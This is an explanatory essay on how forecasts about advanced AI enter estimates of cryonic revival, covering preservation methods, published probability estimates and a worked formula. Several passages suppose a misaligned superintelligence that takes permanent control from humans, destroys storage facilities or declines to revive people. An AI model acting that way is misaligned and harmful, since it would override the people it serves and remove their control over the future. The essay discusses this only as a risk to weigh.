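# How assumptions about advanced AI enter estimates of cryonic revival

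## What a revival estimate measures and where AI comes into it

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a person's body or brain after legal death, usually at very low temperature, in the hope that later technology can revive them. The modern movement goes back to a book Robert Ettinger published in 1962. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) puts the number of preserved people worldwide at several hundred, based on cryonics organisations' reports, with thousands more signed up. No preserved person has been revived, and nobody knows how to do it. Many supporters expect the missing technology to come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science. When anyone with that expectation estimates the chance of revival, they are also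 making a forecast about AI, even if they don't mention it.

### What preservation is supposed to save

The case for cryonics rests on the claim that long-term memories and personality are stored in the brain's physical structure, and so can survive a halt in its activity. Some support comes from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow until the brain's electrical activity ceases. Patients still wake with memory and personality largely intact. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) take the relevant structure to be the connectome (the complete map of connections between brain cells) together with the molecules that govern how signals travel along it. They do not expect short-term memories to survive, because these probably depend on temporary states of the cells.

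If that is right, a legally dead person may still be recoverable, and cryonicists use a different definition of death. Information-theoretic death is the loss of so much brain structure that no technology, however advanced, could recover the person's memories and personality. Cremation causes it, but a few minutes without a heartbeat almost certainly does not. Nobody knows where the line falls between those two cases, because nobody knows exactly how brains store memories. There may be no sharp line if a person can survive in part.

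Preservation tries to stop the decay before that line, and there are two main ways of doing it.

The older method is cooling. Cooling an unprotected brain fills it with ice, which tears cell membranes, so cryonics providers pump cryoprotectants (roughly, medical antifreeze) through the blood vessels. If enough gets in, the tissue vitrifies, meaning it turns glassy instead of freezing, and the body or brain is then stored in liquid nitrogen. But water leaves the brain faster than the cryoprotectant enters it, so the brain shrinks. According to the commentary *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, it can lose half its weight or more, and the compressed tissue is so hard to read under an electron microscope that nobody has yet shown the wiring to be intact. In 2026 Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine partly reversed the shrinkage in rabbit brains and got much clearer images,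 though still not clear enough to follow each nerve fibre. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) reported in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* that the hippocampus of adult mice, a region important for memory, recovered function after vitrification. That is a good sign for cooling, although a mouse hippocampus is very much smaller than a human brain.

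The other way is aldehyde fixation, in which a chemical such as glutaraldehyde locks the brain's structure in place by cross-linking its proteins within minutes. By present medical standards this kills every cell, and no existing technology can undo the cross-links across a brain. But people can inspect the preserved structure, and it tolerates warmer storage. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* describes how a team led by Robert McIntyre combined fixation with cryoprotectant and cold to preserve the synaptic connections across an entire pig brain, and won a prize for it in 2018. As of 2024, McKenzie and colleagues knew of no human brain preserved to the same standard.

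Nectome now sells fixation. The company claims in *Less Dead* that a treated body stays stable for months at room temperature and for centuries at cold temperatures (it plans to use −32 °C). But the procedure must start within twelve minutes of death, which in practice means scheduling it together with medical aid in dying.

How likely is any of this to save the information? Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists to suppose that a brain had gone through fixation and cooling under ideal conditions. The median probability that at least some long-term memories would remain decodable was 41%. But the answers piled up around 10% and around 75%, so the median mostly marks the gap between two camps. The 2026 survey put a similar question to 334 American physicians, about a patient whose scans and biopsies showed intact structure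 down to the synapses, and got a median of 25.5%. Neither number is a chance of revival. Both also assume a far better procedure than many preserved people received, some of whom waited hours or days for it. (The researchers are not neutral, either: Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, "biostasis" being another word for preservation of this kind.)

### The routes back, and where AI enters

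In *Revival of Alcor Patients*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (2018) describes three ways a cryonics organisation such as Alcor might revive people. The first is repair in place, in which microscopic robots tunnel through the blood vessels of the still-frozen body and mend the tissue. The second is scan and rebuild, in which machines record the position and type of every atom, computers work out what the healthy original looked like, and a molecular-scale factory builds it. The third is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs the scanned brain's structure as a program, and the person lives in a machine body or a digital world.

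All of this is far off by ordinary standards. McKenzie and colleagues call the proposals highly speculative and acknowledge that the gap may never close. In the 2025 survey, the neuroscientists' median estimate for the first emulation of a human brain was 2125. A superintelligence might do the necessary research far sooner, which is the hopeful part of AI's role in the estimate.

The other half concerns the goals such a system would pursue. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers or humanity intend, and misaligned otherwise. An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to revive a preserved person but have no reason to do so. It might also have destroyed the facility where the person was stored.

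### "Could it work?" and "will it work for me?"

Cryonics could work in principle and still fail for nearly everyone who tries it. The essay *What is the probability of cryonics working?* compares this to Mars, where somebody is more likely to land than you are. It also collects forecasts from the website Metaculus that show a similar gap. Forecasters gave a 58% chance that at least one person preserved for more than a year would be revived or emulated before 2200. They gave a 5.8% chance that a person who died and went into storage today would ever wake up with their mind and memories essentially intact. The crowds were small (56 and 436 people), and the second question sets a stricter standard of success, so the exact ratio means little.

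High estimates are usually conditional, meaning that they give the probability of revival if certain assumptions hold. Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?* gives 85% or more, but it sets aside "dystopian futures" and assumes both a reasonably good preservation and the arrival of the nanotechnology that revival would need. An overall estimate counts every way of failing, including AI catastrophe. Two people who quote 85% and 5% may therefore differ only in which kind of estimate they were asked for.

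The usual way to build an overall estimate is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. In 1989 Steve Harris listed thirteen conditions, from personal identity having a physical basis to society permitting revivals. If each condition has a 90% chance of being met, the overall estimate is about 25%, and if each has a 70% chance, it is about 1%. This method deserves suspicion because anyone can lower the estimate by splitting one condition into three and giving each part a plausible-sounding 90%.

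The conditions for revival tend to hold or fail together. Merkle gives the example of someone who multiplies the chance that civilisation survives, the chance that the cryonics organisation survives, and the chance that somebody has the resources for a revival. The result is too low because it treats the three as independent. If the organisation survives, so has civilisation, and the resources probably exist too. Advanced AI affects several conditions at once, since how it turns out influences whether the storage survives, whether the technology arrives and who gets to decide about using it.

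### The formula

The remedy is to sort by future first, multiply within each future, and only then add up:

> P(revival) = P(information preserved) × the sum, over possible futures, of [ P(future) × P(storage lasts) × P(revival technology exists) × P(someone chooses to revive) ]

The futures must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 1. Each of the other factors inside the brackets is a probability given that future and success at the earlier steps. "Storage lasts" means that it lasts until revival, which might come after thirty years or three hundred.

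The first factor is outside the sum because it is settled by the time the person goes into storage. AI cannot later recover information that is already lost. A very capable AI might recover more from a badly preserved brain than seems possible from today's microscope images, but the definition of information-theoretic death already allows for the best possible technology. Dementia affects this factor, as does a fatal heart attack that nobody discovers for a week. Merkle puts the risk of serious memory loss from dementia before death at very roughly 10%.

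Premature thawing counts as a storage failure. The first cryonics organisations were badly run, and the bodies in their care thawed and decomposed. The choice of preservation method matters here too, since a fixed brain can stay intact through a cooling failure that would ruin an unfixed one.

Anyone making an estimate has to decide what counts as revival before entering any numbers. In the essay with the Mars comparison, revival includes bringing back a person with most of their core personality but none of their specific memories of facts and events, who then fills in some of the gaps from external records. Someone who insists on 99.9% of the original should use a much lower value for the first factor.

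### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the chance that the information is preserved is 0.4 and there are three possible futures. In the good one, people build aligned superintelligence. In the bad one, AI causes a catastrophe. In the third, transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake science and the economy) never arrives. Every number here is made up to show the arithmetic.

| Future | P(future) | Storage lasts | Technology exists | Someone chooses to revive | Product |
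|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI future | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3240 |
| Bad AI future | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0027 |
| No transformative AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0168 |

The products add up to 0.3435, and multiplying by 0.4 gives an overall estimate of about 13.7%. About 94% of that comes from the good AI future. The bad future adds almost nothing, even though the technology is just as likely to exist there, because storage probably fails and hardly anyone left has both the power and the wish to revive people.

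Swapping the weights, so that the bad future gets 0.5 and the good one 0.3, lowers the estimate to about 8.6%, even though the assumptions about brains and freezers stay the same. On these inputs, each percentage point of probability that moves from the good future to the bad one lowers the chance of revival by about a quarter of a percentage point.

In the same table, an estimate that assumes the good future from the start is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 26%, nearly double the overall estimate of 13.7% from the same inputs. The table also illustrates Merkle's warning about correlated factors. Averaging each factor across the three futures and then multiplying the averages gives about 10.2%, which is too low because the futures where storage lasts are mostly the same ones where someone wants to do the reviving.

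Deciding whether to sign up also requires an estimate of how good or bad the revived life would be in each future. One multiplies each future's product by that value, adds the results, and compares the total with the cost (Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists $45,000 for fixing and keeping a brain). *What is the probability of cryonics working?* uses a simpler calculation, with one probability and one payoff. It measures the payoff by lifespan, and so treats every revival as good. A person who never aged, and died only in accidents at today's rates, might live for 2,000 years or, on another estimate, nearly 9,000.

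A longer life makes a bad revival worse. In the invented example, a life in the bad future would have to be about 120 times as bad as a life in the good future is good before the two cancelled out. Whether that margin is reassuring depends entirely on the 0.05 and the 0.2 in the middle row, and on how bad a very long life can get. Nectome offers its clients a version of this choice. If the company is about to lose custody of the body, the client can choose cremation or stay preserved under whoever takes custody next.

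## How published estimates have counted catastrophe and the choice to revive

People have been estimating the probability that cryonics will work since the 1980s. Most multiply the probabilities of a single chain of conditions, without first dividing possible futures into separate cases. The older calculations have no term for AI, but they do have one for civilisation surviving and usually one or two for somebody being willing to revive the preserved. Anyone who thinks superintelligence will settle both questions has to fit their view of AI into those terms, so they need to know what values people gave them and why.

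### The Harris–Warren equation

Dale Warren, a chemical engineer and Alcor member, based his equation on the Drake equation, which multiplies a chain of factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy we might hear from. The physician Steven Harris (1989) supplied numbers for Warren's equation in *Will Cryonics Work?*, which shares its title with Merkle's essay. Harris counted a revival as a success if some ageless being had at least half of the preserved person's memories and felt, at least at first, like the same person. He gave each condition two values, one for his pessimistic moods and one for his optimistic ones.

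| Condition | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity is physical | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| It lies in brain structure, not electrical activity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The cryonics team gets there in time | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The procedure saves enough memories | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| No accident thaws the brain | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The cryonics organisation doesn't rot from within | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No social or economic collapse closes it | 0.70 | 0.90 |
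| Storage stays legal | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Nanotechnology is physically possible | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| People develop it | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Humanity and the preserved survive it | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Revival is affordable | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Society permits revival | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Product** | **0.0023** | **0.15** |

Nanotechnology here means machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. In this equation, revival depends on nanotechnology, but it might kill everyone first. Many supporters now give superintelligence the same role. The survival factor is the lowest number in the optimistic column and ties for lowest in the pessimistic one.

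Harris had two reasons for setting it so low. The first was that self-copying machines would make dangerous weapons. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* popularised the technology, had proposed safeguards, but Harris thought most of them protected only against accidents.

The second reason was the night sky. A civilisation with self-copying machines could take whole planets apart and use the material to collect nearly all of its star's light, and it would probably spread to other stars. Yet the stars we see are not blocked in this way, and they lack the infrared glow that such engineering would give off. Harris argued that if intelligent life is common, nanotechnology must therefore be either impossible or horribly dangerous, and both are bad news for a preserved person. The argument fails if intelligent life is rare, a view that Harris remarked some nanotechnology enthusiasts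 had lately taken up "with a peculiar fervor".

This is thin support for a 0.2. Intelligent life may really be rare, and a silent galaxy is evidence for "impossible" as well as for "deadly". Harris nevertheless gave the possibility of nanotechnology at least 0.90 and loaded the pessimism onto survival. The argument also carries over badly to AI. A misaligned superintelligence that had destroyed its makers could itself go on to spread and collect starlight, so an empty sky counts against that outcome about as much as against the happy one. (Harris's nanotechnology plague has a similar problem. A footnote suggests that it might travel between stars as seeds too small for us to see.)

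Setting the survival factor to 1 and leaving the other twelve unchanged raises Harris's range from 0.23%–15% to 1.1%–30%. His fear of the technology that would make revival possible therefore lowers his estimate by a factor of two to five. Even if humanity were certain to survive, the other factors would keep the estimate below one in three.

The last two factors cover the choice to revive. Harris didn't expect money to be much of an obstacle, because robot labour would cost almost nothing and historians would prize anyone's memories of twentieth-century life. He worried more that revival might not be permitted. If people stop dying but keep having children, they could run short of room and materials, since the speed of light limits how fast they can spread. A society that has started to restrict births may not welcome preserved people either. Together the two factors come to between 0.43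 and 0.76. Harris took for granted that humans would make the decision.

Mike Perry, a computer scientist, replied in an appendix to the same article. Like Merkle later, he objected to multiplying correlated factors. He replaced Harris's seven social factors, which range from the organisation lasting to society permitting revival, with a single factor based on whether scientists achieve reversible suspension of a brain by vitrification within twenty years. He argued that if they did, nobody could keep denying that preserved people might live again, and society would come to protect them. To calculate the factor, he multiplied the chance of staying in storage for those twenty years by the chance that things go well socially from then on, averaged over success and failure with vitrification. His low values give 0.75 × (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.01), or 0.39, and his high values give 0.86, whereas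 the product of Harris's seven factors is between 0.008 and 0.18. Perry's overall estimate is 13% to 77%.

Correlation can't explain all of that difference. The joint probability of several conditions can't exceed that of the least likely one, so even if Harris's seven were perfectly correlated, their joint probability would be at most 0.20 in the pessimistic column and 0.50 in the optimistic one. The overall estimate would then be about 6% to 41%. Perry's estimate is higher because he also thought catastrophe less likely, reasoning that people who hoped to live for centuries would take more care with nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. But his twenty-year period ended in 2009 without anyone reversibly suspending a human brain. For someone who went into storage in 1989 and is still there, his formula leaves only the branch without vitrification. The chance of a good social outcome in that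 branch is between 0.01 and 0.50, which makes the total 0.3% to 45%.

### Shorter lists and a much longer one

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson published an estimate of the chance of cryonic revival through whole brain emulation, broken into ten factors. He gave nine of them 0.8 and gave 0.5 to the chance that brain science produces workable models of the relevant cell types, for a product of 6.7%. The factor for survival required that civilisation still exist and have kept growing in technical capability. The factor for the choice to revive required that someone be willing and allowed to pay modest costs. Two more factors covered whether the emulated life would seem worth living and whether one should identify with the emulation as much as with one's own child.

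The same year, Roko (2009), a member of the forum LessWrong, estimated the chance of revival at 22.8% from just five factors in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*. Roko gave human civilisation a 50% chance of surviving long enough. If it did, and the preserved brain was still intact, the chance that someone would revive the person into a pleasant society was 95%. These numbers reflect a view that good futures are very good and bad ones mostly destroy technological society, so there are few futures in which people could revive the preserved but choose not to.

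A LessWrong post on this subject leaves out AI. The forum was new and had asked members not to discuss advanced AI until May 2009. One commenter observed that the post could easily stray into that topic.

Another commenter put the chance that civilisation survives at 75%, higher than Roko had, but the chance of revival into a decent society at only 25%. Most of the commenter's other values were also lower than Roko's, and the overall estimate was 3 in 2,048, or about 0.15%.

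Jeff Kaufman's *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011) lists more than thirty things that could go wrong. He gave a 30% chance that all people die, suggesting nuclear war, a comet strike or nanotechnology as causes, and a 20% chance that society falls apart if they survive. He split the choice to revive into several items, including a 30% chance that nobody would be interested in his brain's information and a 40% chance that extracting it would cost too much. His overall estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was 1 in 567.

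The table compares these estimates. The "choice" column combines every term about willingness, permission and cost. The last column gives the total each person would have reached if they had been certain of both survival and the choice to revive.

| Estimate | Civilisation survives | Choice to revive | Total | Total with both certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2009 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.7% | 10.5% |
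| Roko | 0.50 | 0.95 | 22.8% | 48% |
| Commenter on Roko's post | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| Kaufman | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18% | 1.0% |

The highest total is more than 150 times the lowest. Without the factors for survival and choice, it is still about 60 times the lowest, so most of the disagreement is about other factors. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) describes a large part of it. On a bus back from a meetup in New York, Kaufman took five other people through an updated version of his list. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65% down to his own, which had dropped to 1 in 1,500. The widest gap he found was over whether the current procedure, carried out perfectly, preserves everything it needs to. One passenger put the chance of failure at zero, while Kaufman put it at 95% after reading a neuroscientist's pessimistic comments about damage to synapses.

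### Where an AI catastrophe would go

An AI catastrophe doesn't have an obvious place in any of these lists. Suppose a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone and goes on doing science. On Kaufman's list that counts as "all people die", which ends the estimate. On Hanson's it arguably passes the first test, since something like a civilisation still exists and its technical capability is growing, and the failure comes later, when nobody is willing to pay for a revival. If people instead survive but permanently lose control of their future, society may still be orderly, so neither of Kaufman's two catastrophe lines covers the case. It falls under the line about whether anyone is interested in revival. Someone who adds a probability of AI catastrophe to an old survival term without checking what the other terms cover can easily miss some bad futures or count them twice.

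Kaufman guarded against the usual mistake with correlated factors by making each probability conditional on none of the earlier failures having happened, so multiplying them is valid. But this also makes the later questions very hard to answer. To estimate how likely it is that nobody will be interested in your brain, you have to average over every kind of future that is still possible at that point, from a rich human society to a world run by indifferent machines. A single figure of 30% doesn't show what the person making the estimate thinks about each.

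He also left room for "other" failures, at 30% for the storage stage and 40% for revival, which could be read as including AI. But people may give such catch-all categories too little probability. Commenters on Kaufman's second post cited a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to judge the likely causes of a car failing to start. When the researchers left major causes off the list, people moved far too little of the missing probability into "all other problems", and experienced mechanics did much the same. If the same is true of cryonics estimates, an estimator who doesn't list AI will probably give it too little weight, both as a danger and as a source of revival technology.

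### Merkle's 85%

Merkle reaches 85% or more by answering a narrower question. His essay considers four ways of losing the information (before preservation, during it, through premature thawing and through slow damage in storage), and then whether the technology will arrive. Slow damage hardly matters, since background radiation would take about 6,000 years to deliver a dose that is lethal today. The collapse of civilisation would fall under premature thawing, but Merkle says it is difficult to assign probabilities to "dystopian futures" and tells anyone who thinks we are all doomed that they should go and watch television. In a comment on Kaufman's *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* he suggested that predicting such futures has more to do with the forecaster's own depression than with accurate forecasting. He also gives no probability for the choice to revive, because the 85% assumes that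 someone applies the technology once it exists.

Harris and Merkle turn out to be surprisingly close once they answer the same question. Grant Harris a good preservation, a civilisation that survives and stays friendly to cryonics, and technology that people develop and use. Grant him also Merkle's judgement that Alcor will probably last if civilisation does. Ten of the thirteen conditions then drop out, and the three that remain multiply to 86% in the pessimistic column and 97% in the optimistic one. (The match with 85% is partly luck, since the main risk left in Merkle's figure is dementia.)

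The conversion can also be done in reverse, by multiplying Merkle's 85% by Harris's factors for surviving nanotechnology and for the choice to revive. This gives roughly 7% to 32%, without allowing for poor preservation or a failed organisation.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Max More, a philosopher who used to run Alcor, doesn't think anyone should take these totals very seriously. In *What is the probability of cryonics working?* he goes through Harris's conditions and finds only one that might have an objective basis, the chance that the cryonics team gets to the body in time, because organisations with enough cases could count how often that happens. Many of the other twelve concern one-off future events for which there are no statistics, and some depend on what members and their organisations choose to do. He compares people who simply announce a probability that cryonics will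 work to people who announce a 20% or 90% probability that AI will kill us all.

He is right that no past cases support the survival term, since humanity has never lived through the arrival of superintelligence. But a person deciding whether to pay for preservation has to act on some view of the odds, and leaving that view vague doesn't make it better founded. More's objection does rule out precision. The estimates Harris gave in his two moods differ by a factor of 65, so the difference between a total of 6% and one of 7% is not meaningful.

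More still thinks the list of conditions is useful for finding the ones that people can improve. That is sensible advice about paperwork, funding and where to live. He extends it to social upheaval and hostile laws, pointing out that an organisation could move preserved people to another country and eventually into space. He also quotes the cryonicist Thomas Donaldson, who urged his fellow members not to tie their fate to that of mankind or even of the Earth. Moving preserved people might well protect them from a hostile legislature, but it is hard to see where they would be safe from a hostile superintelligence.

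More's essay mentions that people estimate AI doom in the same way. They list what would have to happen (someone builds a general AI, nobody manages to align it, it can act dangerously in the physical world) and multiply the probabilities. Each condition added to this list tends to make doom look less likely, which raises the survival term in a cryonics estimate, while each condition added to the revival list tends to lower the final answer. The same person, with the same beliefs, can therefore come out hopeful or gloomy depending on which list they happened to write in more detail.

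### Estimates from the 2020s

Even recent estimates rarely mention AI. Hanson returned to the subject in *Cryonics Chances* (2024), which polled people on the chance of each of eight steps, given that the earlier ones had gone right. The median answers implied about a 28% chance that a civilisation advanced enough to revive cryonics patients would arise on or near Earth, and about a 19% chance that it would choose to revive them. Hanson thought both answers were much too pessimistic. The lowest figure was 2.7%, for a cryonics organisation and its successors keeping the person frozen for long enough, and the product of all eight medians was 0.099%. None of the steps mentions AI, and the wording doesn't require the advanced civilisation to be human. A respondent who expected machines to replace us could therefore have given a high chance that such a civilisation would arise and a very low chance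 that it would choose to revive anyone.

*Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the blogger niplav (2020), lists "AI failure" among the catastrophes that would prevent revival and mentions transformative AI as something that might bring humanity out of its most dangerous period. But neither has its own term in the revival probability. To get that probability, niplav pooled older estimates, which averaged about 13%, took roughly 10% as typical, and halved it to 5% because many of the people who made those estimates were sympathetic to cryonics. The analysis treats existential risk separately, using the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 16.5% for this century. This risks counting catastrophe twice, since most of the pooled estimates already include a discount for it.

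In *Martin Randall's Shortform* (2025), Randall argued that people who expect advanced AI soon and think it very dangerous should find cryonics less attractive than they used to, and wondered why so few had said so publicly. In reply, niplav reran the model on the assumption that medicine would defeat ageing by 2030. Signing up was then not worth the money at any age, mainly because hardly anyone would need cryonics, and this remained true when existential risk before 2035 was raised to 40%. However, niplav left the chance of revival at 5% and acknowledged not having adjusted it for the possibility of powerful AI arriving soon. Another participant pointed out that a good AI outcome makes revival more likely and a bad one less likely, and thought the chance had fallen overall, but didn't offer a number.

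A 40% risk of catastrophe corresponds to a survival term of 0.6, well within the range of 0.2 to 0.8 that Harris, Hanson, Roko and Kaufman had already used, mostly with other dangers in mind. Someone who replaces nanotechnology or nuclear war with AI in one of those calculations may therefore get much the same total, but adding AI to the other dangers will lower it unless they also raise the chance that the revival technology arrives.

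## How superintelligent science is supposed to make revival possible

Supporters who expect superintelligence to revive people think AI will take over scientific research, the research will produce machines that can repair tissue or scan and emulate a brain, and somebody will use those machines on a preserved person. The first two steps determine one term of the formula, the chance that revival technology exists while the person is still in storage. In the invented example, this chance was 0.9 in both futures with powerful AI and 0.3 in the future without it. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the overall estimate from 13.7% to about 7.9%.

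### From thinking machines to cell repair

In a passage quoted by VICE, Robert Ettinger's 1964 book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, described a second industrial revolution in which machines would replace human brains, as they had replaced muscles in the first. He thought it was "only a matter of time" before computers could really think. But *The Technology of Repair, Revival, and Rejuvenation*, York Porter's 2015 history of revival proposals in Alcor's magazine *Cryonics*, attributes his confidence in revival to the general pace of science in his lifetime. Ettinger imagined "huge surgeon-machines" working on a patient around the clock for decades or even centuries, molecule by molecule where necessary. AI might have brought those machines sooner, but he didn't treat it as a requirement.

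The first detailed repair plans did not involve AI either. In 1969 Jerry White proposed using viruses to carry repair instructions into damaged brain cells. Mike Darwin worried that a virus would need a living cell to work in, so in 1977 he suggested engineered white blood cells that could crawl to the damage and repair or replace dead cells.

Drexler's *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk given at a life-extension conference, made automated science a definite step in the argument for revival. Drexler predicted that computers would help engineers design things faster and that robots would help build them. He expected this "crunching factor" to start in about twenty years, give or take ten, and to compress decades of progress into a fraction of the time.

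Drexler's path to revival began with proteins. Genetic engineers could already make any protein they could specify, he said, but nobody could reliably design a chain that would fold into the right shape. Once engineers could do this, they would build simple machines out of proteins and use these to build tougher ones. Eventually they would have assemblers, the self-copying machines that Harris later feared, though whether these are possible is still disputed. With assemblers they could make computers small enough to fit inside a cell and direct tools that find and mend molecular damage.

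A year later, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* added that engineers would design molecular machines in computer simulations before the first assembler was built, so years of design work could turn into hardware very suddenly. Drexler also explained how enough repair machines would be produced. A self-copying machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second takes about 17 minutes to copy itself. If every copy does the same, and the raw materials last, there are more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. In both works, automation speeds up work that Drexler thought human engineers could do anyway.

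In a passage from the book, reproduced in the blog post *a door to future* (2018), he concluded from this that people choosing preservation now have to judge today's procedures by the ultimate abilities of future medicine. This is reasonable, but it means that supporters can make any procedure look better by expecting more from future science, and those who assume superintelligence can expect a great deal.

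Ralph Merkle's plans don't depend on AI arriving soon. Merkle (1994) argued that people already in storage could wait a few centuries for repair technology. Supporters writing in 2026, some of them with links to Nectome, gave AI a much larger role. They hope that AI systems will design better AI systems until these far surpass human scientists and start solving disease and ageing, in which case preserved people might wake closer to 2050 than to 2350. But they also recommended preservation in case AI progress stalls, so for them too AI mainly affects when revival would happen.

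Given enough time, the claim that AI only makes a technology arrive sooner is true of almost any technology. For cryonics, the claim is much less reassuring if storage is likely to fail before revival becomes possible without AI.

### What AI would have to do on each route

Merkle outlined repair in place in 2008 with Robert Freitas, a specialist in medical nanorobots who later wrote a book on it, *Cryostasis Revival* (2022). In the version Merkle published in 2018, the robots are about two microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and they tunnel along the blood vessels to get within about 20 microns of every point in the brain. They then assess the surrounding tissue. Where the cryoprotectant got in and the damage is slight, they let the tissue warm up and finish the repairs in liquid. Where it didn't get in, they record the position of every molecule, and computers outside the body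 work out how to rebuild the region so that it fits the sound tissue next to it.

Larger computers would heat the tissue, so the robots carry only small ones, and outside machines have to direct the work. Stationing one robot in every 40-micron cube of a 1.2-litre brain would take about 19 billion robots, more than any human team could supervise. Drexler (1985) had already written, in a picture caption, that a computer would orchestrate the whole repair. Directing them requires automation on an enormous scale, but perhaps not superintelligence, since most of the robots would be doing similar jobs under similar rules. Judging what a badly damaged region used to look like is harder.

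In the second route, scan and rebuild, that judgement covers the whole brain. Merkle imagines rows of microscopic probes reading the exposed surface of the brain atom by atom. They store several copies of the data, remove the layer they have just read and start on the next. At the speeds he assumes, they would read and remove about a millimetre a day and finish a brain in roughly a hundred days. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would then infer the brain's original healthy structure, and the molecular-scale factory would build it.

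To learn this, the software needs examples of brains before and after damage, but none exist for real human brains at atomic detail. Merkle suggests simulating healthy tissue, applying simulated preservation damage to it, and training the software to undo that damage. He acknowledges that software trained this way may do badly on real scans, since the simulated damage could differ from real damage in important ways.

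The amount of computing required is also very large. Merkle divides the brain into about 10²⁷ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each the width of a small atom, and allows a billion calculations for each, or 10³⁶ in total. He thinks the electricity might cost as little as $10,000, but this assumes molecular computers that he designed with Freitas and others and that nobody has built. AI chips of the mid-2020s perform roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ calculations per joule, so the same job on those chips would use the whole world's energy supply for well over a century. This version of the route therefore needs hardware made with nanotechnology as well as clever software.

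Merkle points out that a coarser scan may be enough. Using voxels ten nanometres wide, roughly the resolution of today's best brain maps, would reduce the number of voxels by a factor of a million. The electricity to run existing chips would then cost billions of dollars per person, which is still absurdly expensive but no longer impossible.

The third route, whole brain emulation, does not need the factory, but AI software would have to use each neuron's shape, connections and chemistry to predict how it would respond to any pattern of signals. Researchers cannot make a preserved neuron fire to test its response, so the software would have to learn the rules from other brains, whose activity had been recorded before their structure was examined, and apply those rules to a brain that has been preserved for decades. Merkle thinks emulation might become available before the other two routes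 because it does not require manufacturing a body. It is useful only to someone who believes that a running copy of their brain would be them.

Merkle proposes a way to test whichever route researchers choose, though it would be slow. Tiny recorders in the brain of a terminally ill volunteer would capture every nerve impulse, and researchers would use the recordings to build an emulation. After the volunteer's death, they would preserve the brain by the old methods, scan it, build a second emulation from the scan, and compare the two without running the second. The percentage that matches is the "revival fidelity". Merkle rules out reviving a volunteer as a test, because a botched revival might create a new person who is suffering and never consented.

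Suitable volunteers might be scarce in a world that can cure nearly everything. A superintelligence could design better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still need evidence about damaged human brains.

Max More thinks well-preserved people may not need nanotechnology. For someone vitrified with little damage, revival might only require rewarming the tissue evenly, washing out the cryoprotectant and treating whatever killed them. The mouse hippocampus that recovered after vitrification is a small step in that direction. Reviving someone from a well-fixed brain might require only better microscopes and an emulation.

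If More is right, revival no longer depends on two of Harris's thirteen conditions: that nanotechnology is physically possible and that people develop it. Removing them raises Harris's estimate by only 3% to 17% of its value, because he thought both very likely. The increase is much larger for anyone who doubts that assemblers can exist. But More's suggestion helps only people who were preserved well, and many of those already in storage were not.

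### What AI had done by late 2026

AI has made the most progress on the first step of Drexler's path. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Working out a single structure had often taken a doctoral student years. In 2025, a team at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked. This work is relevant to White's proposal, although the viruses have only about 5,400 genetic letters each and can only kill bacteria.

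In August 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in biology, where researchers have to grow cells and wait for results. There had been very little progress on the later steps of Drexler's path, and nobody had built an assembler or anything resembling a robot that works in frozen tissue.

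Brain mapping had come further. In 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. AI traced the cells through millions of microscope images, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. At the same rate, the corrections would take about 20 million person-years, so better software would have to do nearly all of that work.

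In 2025 another large team mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. They had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Emulation needs this kind of paired data, but a human brain is more than a million times larger than the mapped volume, and the mouse was healthy until the researchers preserved its brain under ideal conditions.

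In 2026, supporters still said that emulating a fly might happen soon, with a mouse after that. Nobody had yet read a memory out of a preserved brain, though researchers working on it expected to succeed within five years. Doing so would be strong evidence that preservation keeps the right information, but most of the work of revival would remain, because building a whole mind that runs is a much larger task.

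### What no amount of intelligence can recover

An AI that reconstructs a brain is working backwards from the remains to the original. However intelligent it is, it has to obey a rule that information theorists call the data processing inequality:

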